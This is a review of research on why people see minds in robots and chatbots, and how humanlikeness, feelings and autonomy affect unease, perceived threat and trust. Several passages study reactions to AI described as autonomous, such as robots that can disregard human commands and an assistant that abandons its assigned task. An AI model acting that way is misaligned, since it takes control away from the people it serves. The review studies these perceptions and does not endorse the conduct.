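The researchers used QBo, a robot about 46 centimetres tall with wheels, no limbs and a head that turns. Each of the 53 participants whose data they analysed came to two sessions a week apart, and moved in time with the robot in only one of them. In one group, participants turned their heads as they liked, and the robot either copied them through a motion tracker on their cap or moved at random. In the other group, the robot moved at random, and participants either copied it or avoided copying it. Everyone then rated the extent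 to which QBo had intentions, feelings and other mental capacities, and decided how much of a sum of money to give it.

Neither the ratings nor the gifts differed reliably between the sessions. The table gives the average mind attribution ratings, on a scale from 10 to 70.

| Who led the movements | Moving in time | Not moving in time |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| Robot | 28.0 | 28.2 |

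The group in which participants led is the better test of unpredictability, because the robot was predictable in one session and random in the other. When the robot led, it moved at random in both sessions. The group where participants led showed the larger difference, in the direction the unpredictability account predicts, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against both explanations. By the researchers' calculations, the ratings were only about twice as likely if synchrony had no effect as if it had one. The experiment might also have missed a real effect. Ratings were low in every condition, so participants may have found it hard to see much of a mind in QBo whatever it did. Between the short spells of head movements, they also completed 256 trials of a reaction-time task in which the robot always responded after the same delay, so even the random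 version may have seemed mechanical by the time they filled in the questionnaires. Heijnen and colleagues say that either their design was poor or synchrony does not affect anthropomorphism.

The explanations are compatible, since the three-factor theory allows for both. A machine may seem to have a mind because it has a human voice, and that impression may grow stronger when the machine does something strange.

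### Does unpredictability explain the minds people see in chatbots?

The share of people who think chatbots are conscious depends on the question. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 American adults thought ChatGPT might have at least some subjective experience. When Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, one in five said yes. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimate for 2024 was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.

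These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone who sees a 5% chance that sentient AI exists has not ruled it out, so she could be among the two-thirds in the first study, but she would probably not say that it exists. The median member of the public gave a 30% chance that it would exist by 2034, and the median researcher gave 25%. Most people therefore seem to have been unsure about machine consciousness, with few convinced that it already existed.

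The surveys offer little evidence that unpredictability makes people see a mind in a machine. In Colombatto and Fleming's study, more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. If they had seen a mind in it mainly because it was unpredictable, one might expect the impression to fade as they learned what to expect. The finding does not rule out unpredictability, because people who see a mind in ChatGPT may choose to use it more, and its answers stay partly random however much they use it.

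People may also see a mind in a chatbot because it is fluent. It answers in whole sentences, refers to itself as "I" and apologises for its mistakes, which gives people many reasons to apply what they know about humans. *Mirages* points out that effectance motivation and the wish for company describe the user's state of mind and leave out the qualities of the dialogue system. Two equally lonely and equally puzzled users might see very different amounts of mind if one is using a chatbot and the other a malfunctioning printer.

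Some people also come to chatbots for company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more. The researchers did not assign that desire at random, so other differences between people could explain the link. Still, the theory predicts this link, and the chatbot does not have to be surprising for it to occur.

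The kind of mind people see in a machine may help explain why they see one. Waytz and Young's *Two Motivations for Two Dimensions of Mind* (2014), which studied how people see members of other human groups, links effectance motivation to attention to agency, and the wish to connect with others to attention to experience. If the same is true of machines, a puzzling chatbot should seem to have plans, while a lonely user should be more likely to think a chatbot has feelings. American adults rated ChatGPT much higher on planning and reasoning than on fear and happiness, which fits an explanation based on effectance. But people may also credit ChatGPT with reasoning because it answers difficult questions well, and that reason would hold even if they could predict every answer.

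Fluency and unpredictability are hard to separate in a chatbot, because human conversation is somewhat unpredictable. A friend asked the same question on two days will not use exactly the same words. A chatbot that repeated its answers word for word would sound like a recorded announcement, even if the answers were well written. Some variation in wording may therefore make a chatbot seem more human without making users feel they need to explain it. A sudden refusal of a harmless request is unpredictable in a different way, and the user may well ask what the chatbot "wants", much as a driver does when her car will not start.

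An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by drawing a chatbot's replies from a fixed stock. Some participants would use a version that always gives the same reply to a question, and others a version that picks at random among replies of equal quality. Half of each group would get replies in natural language and half in stilted phrases. If effectance motivation is at work, people should see more of a mind in the random version even when its language is stilted, and the difference between the versions should grow when the researchers pay people to predict the replies. If people are responding only to fluency, they should see more of a mind in the chatbot when its language is natural, and paying them should have no effect.

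## When does an AI that seems to have a mind frighten people?

Whether people fear an AI system that seems to have a mind appears to depend on which mental capacities they attribute to it and whether they think they can still control it. In several experiments, machines that supposedly had feelings made people uneasy, while machines that acted on their own seemed more dangerous. Unease and perceived threat are different reactions, and some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measured different ones.

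### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese scientist Masahiro Mori suggested that as robots become more humanlike, people like them more, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human makes people uncomfortable, and the discomfort disappears only if the robot fully resembles a person. A toy robot with a square head may be charming, while a silicone face that blinks a little too slowly is repellent. The dip in liking just before full resemblance is called the "uncanny valley".

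In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022) considered 468 studies and included the 72 that met their criteria. They found no consensus on theory or methods. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) write in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* that hardly any robots in current research look human enough to test whether people start to like robots again once they look more human than those in the uncanny valley.

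Many explanations of why humanlike robots seem eerie concern their appearance. The robots may remind people of death, or their facial features may look abnormal. Diel and MacDorman (2021) compared nine kinds of theory in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* by asking 136 people to rate how eerie and cold ten kinds of stimuli seemed. The results supported configural processing, the perception of how something's parts are arranged as a whole. People are very good at this with faces, so they may notice when an artificial face is slightly wrong. Replicas of animals can also be eerie, which would be surprising if the feeling arose only when a machine seemed to have a human mind.

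### Do machines that seem to feel make people uneasy?

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike robot is unnerving because its face makes people think it can feel. They recruited people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw only the wiring at the back.

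On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), unease averaged 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among those who saw the wiring. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of experience, such as pain and fear, but no more capable of agency, such as planning or self-control. Participants who attributed more experience to the robot were more uneasy, but the agency they attributed to it made no difference. However, the experimenters knew which video each person was watching, and even the robot with a face caused little unease.

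In the next experiment, the researchers gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer, with no face. One version was simply very powerful, another could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and a third could plan ahead and act independently. In another experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not feel, or that he could not plan. The table shows both groups' average unease on the same five-point scale.

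| Description | Computer | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| Experience added (computer) or removed (man) | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| Agency added (computer) or removed (man) | 1.36 | 1.98 |

Gray and Wegner concluded that people are uneasy when something breaks their expectations about what can feel. This kind of surprise differs from being unable to predict what a machine will do. An accountant could be certain that a computer will run the payroll correctly and still be disturbed to learn that it feels fear.

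One of their results complicates this explanation. They asked 28 other people how well words for agency and experience describe typical humans and computers. These people said both kinds of words fitted humans much better, by about the same margin. A computer that plans should therefore have been about as surprising as one that feels, yet it caused hardly any unease. The researchers suggest that people's emotional expectations differ from the expectations they report, and that experience matters more to the emotional ones.

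Only about 15 people read each description of the computer, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But Grundke and colleagues cite later studies that found a similar pattern for robots and smart speakers. In one study, people found a robot with feelings the eeriest, followed by a robot with agency and then one that was merely a tool.

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had participants watch two digital characters respond to each other emotionally in virtual reality. They presented the characters as controlled either by people or by a computer, and their behaviour as either scripted or autonomous. Participants were averse to the characters when they believed they were watching emotionally aware computers. Stein and Ohler connect this aversion to a threat to human distinctiveness, because empathy and understanding others are seen as especially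 human traits.

A humanlike body may also unsettle people, even when they attribute little mind to the AI. Pauketat and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found a complex AI eerie with or without a humanlike body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one.

### When seeming to have a mind makes robots less eerie

Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016), in *Now you feel it, now you don’t*, found nearly the opposite. They showed 155 people 40 images of a robot interacting with a person, such as by giving directions or a hug. Participants found the robot eerier when it seemed less intelligent and, to a lesser extent, when it seemed less capable of emotion. Once the researchers controlled for how animate and humanlike the robot looked, its apparent capacity for emotion no longer predicted eeriness.

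In a second study, 106 students and staff at a university in Abu Dhabi rated 20 images of robots with people and 20 matching images of two people. People in the images seemed eerier when they seemed less capable of emotion, as with the unfeeling man in the earlier experiment. For robots, apparent capacity for emotion made no difference to eeriness, and a lack of usefulness was the strongest predictor. A robot hugging someone might be eerie, for instance, because viewers cannot see what the hug is for.

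These studies tested something different from the supercomputer experiment, so they do not refute it. Gray and Wegner told people that a computer could feel, while Quadflieg and colleagues let people form their own impressions from images. A viewer who decides for herself that a robot looks caring may find nothing strange in it, whereas being told that a computer feels hunger invites disbelief. The image ratings are also correlational. Someone who finds a robot pleasant for another reason may rate it as both more intelligent and less eerie.

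But the image studies show that people can attribute more of a mind to a robot without finding it eerier. The studies also distinguished eeriness from dislike. In the first study, robots that seemed more emotional were more likeable but less believable. Giving a robot an emotional manner might therefore make it more appealing but also make people doubt what they see.

People's reactions also depend on what the machine can find out about them. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel described a robot called Ellix to 335 people in one experiment and 536 in another. Some read that it could detect their thoughts, and others that it could detect their emotions. People found the thought-detecting robot eerier and rated it worse overall. This reverses the usual pattern for a machine's own mind, where feelings unsettle people more than thoughts do.

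The researchers had predicted this because people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to control what they show. A shop assistant can smile at a rude customer, but she has no practice in hiding her thoughts from someone who could read them. The result suggests that people object to losing control over what others know about them. It provides little evidence about whether they would mind a robot that had its own thoughts but did not read theirs.

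People also differ in how they react to the same machine. In two experiments with 391 and 617 participants, Grundke and colleagues described either a simple tool robot or one that could think and feel. The difference in eeriness between the two was larger among people who already disliked robots and smaller among those with an affinity for technology. A general tendency to anthropomorphise had no significant effect, so readily seeing minds in things does not seem to make a robot's mind more frightening. Because the second robot had both agency and experience, these experiments cannot show which of them caused the unease.

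### Robots that can disregard commands

Few people who find a robot creepy expect it to hurt them. Studies of robot autonomy have more often measured perceived threat, which concerns harm, than creepiness. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

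People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, had more negative attitudes to them, and were more opposed to robotics research. The researchers distinguished realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) from identity threats (to what makes humans distinctive). Both helped to explain the negative attitudes and the opposition to research, but realistic threats often explained them better.

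This seems to conflict with the finding that a supercomputer with agency made people no more uneasy than an ordinary one. That computer could plan and act independently, but nothing in its description suggested that it would disobey. A satnav that works out its own route has some agency, but the driver can still ignore it. If it could also lock the steering wheel, the driver would have good reason to worry. People may accept a machine that makes decisions as long as they can overrule it.

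In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) measured control more directly. They invited 125 people to interact with a virtual reality character that participants took to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. Those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

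The evidence is correlational, so people may have felt threatened before they felt a lack of control. Someone who instantly dislikes a machine that is judging her personality may later report that she had little control over the encounter. Still, the study indicates that concern about control and concern about human status can be distinct, and that both can contribute to fear of the same machine.

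### Comparing autonomy with sentience

The experiments so far mostly examined either feelings or autonomy, but people easily infer one from the other. Pauketat and colleagues set out to separate them. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. These correspond roughly to agency and experience.

The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total. In the first, 124 people explained what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belonged to each. Free will appeared under both, which shows how closely people connect the two ideas. In the third, 150 people tested the descriptions the researchers planned to use.

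Four preregistered experiments followed, with 2,702 participants. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, so that they cannot choose them to fit the results.) Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that did calculations and summarised information. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently of others. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and chose to read about wind instead. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed contented long afterwards.

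The first experiment compared an autonomous Corion with one that lacked autonomy, and the second did the same for sentience. The third and fourth used all four combinations of autonomy and sentience. After reading about the assistant, participants rated its mind and answered questions about AI in general, including whether AI might harm people and whether governments should ban some advanced forms of it.

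Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on how much mind people attributed to Corion. The effects here are given as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Autonomy increased mind attribution by 1.47 in the first experiment, and sentience increased it by 2.14 in the second. People who read that Corion was sentient also thought it much more autonomous (1.64), although its description had not mentioned autonomy.

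The results for perceived threat differed. The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*. The autonomy figures of 0.24 and 0.11 are conversions from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived threat | Sentience: perceived threat | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher (0.28) | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested |
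| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher (0.32) | Not tested | Higher (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Higher (0.24) | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher (0.11) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Autonomy raised perceived threat in every experiment, but only slightly, and the effect was smallest in the largest experiment. Sentience raised it only in the second experiment, where people could assume that a sentient Corion was also autonomous. When later descriptions specified whether Corion was autonomous, sentience made no clear difference. Pauketat and colleagues therefore suggest that sentience seems threatening when it leads people to infer autonomy, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports this. They also note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when news coverage of AI had changed.

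The paper's meta-analysis combines 42 effects from the four experiments. The average effect was 0.72 for autonomy (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.15) and 0.92 for sentience (0.45 to 1.40). In a direct comparison, sentience had a reliably larger effect than autonomy (0.90 versus 0.70). These averages don't measure fear alone, because they combine perceived threat with mind attribution, moral concern for AI, support for bans, and checks on whether participants had noticed the description. One of those checks had an effect of 3.20. Sentience still had the larger average effect when the checks were excluded, but averaging such different reactions can hide that autonomy was the more consistent source of perceived threat.

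Effects on support for bans were absent or inconsistent, even though people who saw AI as more harmful were also more in favour of bans (correlations between 0.45 and 0.58). This may be because the effects on threat were small. If about half of the 0.28 increase in threat in the first experiment had carried over to support for bans, the effect would have been about 0.14. The actual effect was 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from chance with 254 people. A paragraph about one imaginary assistant is also unlikely to change many people's views on global regulation.

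The stories were hypothetical, and the questions about threat measured people's judgement of AI in general rather than their fear of Corion, which had read about the wind and done nothing alarming.

### Why does autonomy seem threatening?

An autonomous machine may seem threatening because it challenges human status, because people cannot control it, or because they cannot predict it. Each of these would lead to a different fear. A novelist might feel diminished by a program that writes better dialogue than she does, even if it obeys her. Passengers can predict a driverless taxi that takes the same route every day, but they cannot control it if it has no stop button.

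The evidence that status matters is fairly good. Złotowski and colleagues measured identity threats separately from realistic ones, and Liebold and colleagues measured attitudes to human uniqueness and situational control separately. But concern about status is unlikely to be the full explanation, since realistic threats were often the stronger explanation in the video experiment. Realistic threats also differ from unpredictability, because a worker may fear a robot when she can predict exactly when it will replace her.

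Other studies suggest that feeling in control affects how people react to AI. In an Austrian experiment, 92 people watched a video of a worker and a robot assembling a kitchen mixer. In one version the robot followed commands, and in the other it decided the order of the steps and told the worker what to do, although he could veto its decisions. The more agency people attributed to the robot, the less control they felt (correlation −0.42). When people felt they had little control, attributing more agency to the robot went with negative attitudes. Pauketat and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted emotion-aware chatbots more when they felt in control of them.

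Feeling powerless in general may matter less than lacking control over a particular machine. In the second study by Quadflieg and colleagues, half of the participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and half about a time when they had felt powerless, before rating images of robots. In both groups, robots seemed less eerie the more intelligent they appeared, and this link was only somewhat weaker among the powerless. If powerlessness made machine minds frightening, the powerless group should have shown the opposite pattern. Remembering a time of powerlessness does not recreate the experience of being unable to switch off a robot, so the result leaves open how much control over a particular machine matters.

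None of these studies isolated unpredictability. A robot that can disregard commands is harder both to predict and to control, as is the robot that gave the Austrian worker instructions. Pauketat and colleagues made unpredictability part of their idea of autonomy, which included spontaneous action in an unpredictable world, but they reported no measure of how predictable or controllable Corion seemed. Corion's decision to read about the wind was unexpected, made without orders and somewhat human, so any of these three qualities could explain the small rise in perceived threat. Experiments with electric shocks make it plausible that unpredictability adds to fear when a machine could do serious harm. For autonomous AI, there is more direct evidence that people fear losing control.

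## Does making an AI humanlike make people trust it more?

Making an AI system more humanlike sometimes increases people's trust in it, but the effect is often small, and several experiments found none. People more consistently trust a system when they think it is intelligent, whether or not it seems human. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating three different approaches as the same. Some researchers changed how a system looked or talked, some changed only how they described it, and others measured which mental capacities people attributed to it.

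### A self-driving car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (2014), a widely cited paper, found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it was humanlike. Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and described what was about to happen. The last group had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations from nearly the same script.

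After about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These ratings measured how much of a mind people saw in the car. Participants also answered eight questions about trust, such as how safe they would feel if they owned the car. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The crash was almost impossible to avoid and was clearly the other driver's fault.

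The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer. They measured how much each driver's heart rate rose in the 20 seconds after the crash, and 42 students rated how startled the drivers looked on video. The table gives the averages. Mind ratings run from 0 to 10, and on the other measures zero is roughly the average for all participants.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
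|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attributed to the car | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

People in the Iris group were calmer than those in the plain self-driving car (Cohen's *d* of 0.68, a medium to large effect), but the difference in reported trust could have been due to chance. The evidence that the name and voice increased trust therefore comes mainly from how people reacted to the crash. Calmness is an indirect measure of trust, since a friendly voice might soothe a driver who trusts the car's steering no more than before. Waytz and colleagues reported heart rate only in combination with the startle ratings, and the two were weakly correlated (0.28), so they may not reflect the same thing.

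Participants blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car. The researchers attributed this to people blaming a competent driver less when someone else hits her. They expected that people would have given a humanlike car more credit if it had avoided the crash. The experiment provides no evidence about crashes that the car causes, for which a humanlike car might receive more blame.

Mind ratings statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust. But this analysis also included the ordinary car, so part of the link may reflect the difference between driving and letting a car drive itself. The mind ratings were also close to ratings of competence. They included how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events, and rating a car highly on these is almost the same as saying you trust it to drive.

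### Humanlike chatbots

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers varied whether it had a human photo or a picture of a computer, whether its name was David or a code beginning with "bot", and whether it wrote in a friendly or a mechanical style. They assigned the eight resulting versions at random.

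Writing style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and the name made no difference. The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that anthropomorphism lowered perceived risk by increasing trust. None of the eight versions produced clearly more trust than the others. Humanlikeness was linked to trust only when the researchers compared people by how humanlike they *felt* the chatbot was. On seven-point scales, each extra point of felt humanlikeness was associated with 0.22 points more trust in the chatbot's competence and 0.40 points more in its goodwill.

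These findings are compatible because the design had so little effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The fully human version scored only 0.57 points higher on humanlikeness than the fully mechanical one. If the links between humanlikeness and trust are causal, a difference that small would raise trust in competence by about 0.13 points and trust in goodwill by about 0.23, which an experiment with roughly 157 people per version could easily miss. But the links may not be causal, since someone who likes the chatbot's advice may rate it highly on both humanlikeness and trust.

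People who trusted the chatbot's competence more perceived less risk, but trust in its goodwill had no such association. The pattern also depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among those who rated their knowledge low, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated, through trust in competence, with a perceived risk about 0.09 points lower. Among those who rated it high, this reduction was only 0.06 points, and it was outweighed by a separate association between humanlikeness and a perceived risk 0.16 points higher. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take a warm tone as a sign of salesmanship. However, they did not test anyone's knowledge, so the people who rated theirs high may just have been confident.

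A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that humanlike design does not necessarily increase trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to different versions of a chatbot, all running on the same language model. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex and a warm tone, used slang and emojis, and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and used a neutral, factual tone.

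People rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. They then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts were almost identical between versions (Cohen's *d* of 0.002), and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change either.

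The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a humanlike version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had the humanlike name and style but not the warmth. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, so these differences need replication. The conversations were also about everyday topics such as food, and the results might differ for more serious questions, such as one about a breast lump.

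### The robot that gave random advice

People may need to trust a machine more when they are unsure of their own judgement. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, created this uncertainty in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

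The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people). In the second experiment, their first answers were right 65% of the time, but their final answers after the robot disagreed were right only 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

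Making the robot more humanlike had little effect on how often people followed its advice. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answers 68% of the time if it was a humanoid that talked and gestured, 69% if it was a machine that talked, and 65% if it was a machine that gave its advice in a text box. Conversation may have increased reliance slightly, but a human shape did not increase it further.

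Participants were more likely to follow a robot if they thought it was intelligent. In the second experiment they also rated the robots as better at the task than themselves, on average. These judgments seem to explain more of their reliance than humanlikeness does, since they did not see the humanoid as more intelligent than the text-box machine. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers had started out less confident, at 49% on average, than those who resisted the robot's advice, at 66%.

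### Humanlike descriptions

Companies and journalists can also make a system seem human without changing how it works, for instance by writing that it "knows" or "decides" things. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such language affects trust. They wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each of 16 invented products, including a language tutor, a legal adviser and a driverless commuter vehicle. The 954 participants compared pairs of similar products, one described in each way, and chose the one they would trust more or the one they thought would work better for its users.

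When choosing for themselves, participants picked the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%, close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance. The kind of product mattered more. People tended to prefer humanlike descriptions of personal assistants in both of the paper's studies, but in the first they preferred plain descriptions of drones.

The method may have hidden some effects. Participants chose between two different products each time, so they could ignore the wording and pick whichever seemed less dangerous. One participant wrote that they would trust AI more with goods than with people. The descriptions were also under 80 words, and nobody used the products.

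Longer messages can have more influence. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions and remembering things. The machine and tool videos affected trust in the models' answers but not the mental capacities people attributed to them, so a message can affect trust without making people think AI has more of a mind.

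### Intelligence and feelings

If people trust a chatbot more because they think it is intelligent, those who see intelligence in it should take more of its advice, while those who see feelings in it need not. Colombatto and colleagues found this pattern with ChatGPT. On each population question, participants saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could then change their own. When the answers conflicted, they switched 58% of the time.

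People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25) but took slightly less of it in the task (−0.10). Reported trust alone would have suggested that seeing a chatbot as conscious makes people rely on it. In the driving simulator, by contrast, the humanlike features had a clearer effect on people's reactions than on their reported trust.

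Although the study was correlational, participants do not seem to have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because they had just followed its advice. About half of them rated it before the task, and their intelligence ratings were similar to those of participants who rated it afterwards. The choice of task may be a bigger limitation, since someone who wants advice about a divorce may care more about whether a chatbot can feel than someone comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany.

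People can also see a system as intelligent simply because it works well. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 people to judge a translation program that had no face, voice or personality. Some translations stayed close to the original, while others were easier to read but left more out. For simple stories, people who saw the more faithful translations rated the program as more intelligent, attributed more agency to it and trusted it more, even though its design was no more humanlike.

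The table sets out the findings according to what differed between the groups or individuals in each study.

| What differed | Study | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: name, gender and voice | Waytz and colleagues | Calmer in a crash, no clear change in reported trust |
| Behaviour: photo, name and writing style | Reani and colleagues | No clear change |
| Behaviour: name, informal style and warmth | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | No change overall |
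| Behaviour: speech and human shape | Holbrook and colleagues | Slightly more reliance with speech |
| Description: short product pitch | Inie and colleagues | No overall preference |
| Attributed intelligence | Colombatto and colleagues | More advice taken |
| Attributed experience | Colombatto and colleagues | Slightly less advice taken |

A likely explanation is that humanlike design increases trust when it makes a system seem more competent. Iris's name and voice led people to rate the car as smarter, and those people were calmer in the crash. The warm, informal chatbot seemed more human but no more competent, and people did not entrust more points to it. If so, a friendly tone might help a companion app but do little for an investment adviser, whose customers mainly want to know whether it understands markets. But none of these experiments varied perceived competence separately from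 humanlikeness, so the explanation remains untested.

### Can seeming human reduce trust?

People may also worry more about betrayal when a machine seems to make its own choices. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theoretical *Academy of Management Review* article on this idea. A customer who thinks of an investment program as a tool will be annoyed if it loses her money. If she thinks it chose to recommend a bad fund, she may feel betrayed, and fear of feeling that way may put her off using it. A humanlike name and voice could therefore make an AI system seem more capable but also make people warier of it.

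The article also argues that people who see little agency in a system base their trust on its designers, while those who see a lot base it on the system itself. The blame scores for Iris cannot test this, because they combined blame for the car, its engineers and its manufacturer. The crash was also another driver's fault, so participants had no reason to feel betrayed by Iris.

INSEAD Knowledge describes a model but reports no experiment. The model fits the finding by Pauketat and colleagues that people saw slightly more threat in AI after reading about an autonomous assistant, although threat is not the same as betrayal. The model is harder to reconcile with the translation study, in which trust rose with the agency people attributed to the program. But a translation program has few ways to betray anyone, so people may worry about betrayal only when a system could act against them.

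### Does a humanlike machine feel more predictable?

Humanlike design might also build trust by making a machine feel predictable. People have a lifetime of practice predicting other people, so a car with a name and a voice might seem easier to predict than a silent one. Some evidence supports parts of this account. Participants in an earlier study, described above, felt better able to predict a robot, a puppy and other subjects after writing about them in human terms.

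People also come to trust a machine as they get used to it working. In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. As the robot kept working, their trust rose quickly and they checked on the cat less often. Perceived predictability may explain this, but a growing belief that the robot was competent may also explain it.

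None of these studies measured whether humanlike design affects trust by changing how predictable the AI seems. Waytz and colleagues treated predictability and competence as separate parts of trust and made their prediction about competence. Both groups in the self-driving cars heard nearly the same information about what was coming, so extra warnings cannot explain why the Iris group was calmer. Iris might still have felt more predictable, but the researchers did not report whether she did.

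Humanlike design can make a system less predictable. The chatbot Alex was designed to vary the speed and length of its replies, as people do in conversation. If its human manner made it feel familiar but its irregular replies made it harder to predict, the two effects on trust could have cancelled out. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may take less advice from a chatbot with apparent feelings because they expect it to be volatile or unpredictable, but they did not test this.

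The hypothesis is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by varying how regularly a system behaves, and by asking people how well they can predict its behaviour before measuring their trust. If predictability explains the effect, a human voice should add little trust when everyone can already predict what the machine will do.

### Was the extra trust warranted?

Most of the trust gained through humanlike design was unwarranted, because the experiments changed a system's manner without making it more trustworthy. Iris drove no better than the nameless car. If drivers of the nameless car were too wary, people who trusted Iris more might have been closer to the right level of trust, but only by luck. The experiment could not establish the right level because it did not test how safely the car drove.

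The robot's advice in the drone simulation was random, so participants had no good basis for relying on it. They were not necessarily foolish to follow it, because they were unsure of what they had seen, they had reason to think that a robot built to process images might do better, and nobody told them when it was wrong. They relied slightly more on the robots that talked, which was also unwarranted because the robots' speech had no connection with the accuracy of their advice.

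The advice in the ChatGPT study actually came from earlier participants. It was right about 62% of the time, as were people's own first answers, so following it neither helped nor hurt them on average. People who received more accurate advice were no more likely to take it, and people did not rely on it less as they saw more of it. This suggests that they relied on what they already believed about ChatGPT, though they got no feedback on their answers and so had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was.

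Some changes in trust did follow the quality of the system. In a follow-up by Chen and colleagues with 604 people, those who had watched the video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This change was appropriate because a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer.

The translation study found warranted trust under narrower conditions. People trusted the program more when it translated simple stories more faithfully. With difficult literary and philosophical prose, they did not reliably rate the more faithful version higher, even with the original beside it. They may have struggled to tell which version was better. If so, even a large improvement in the program would not have made them trust it more.

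## How well can people tell what an AI system will do?

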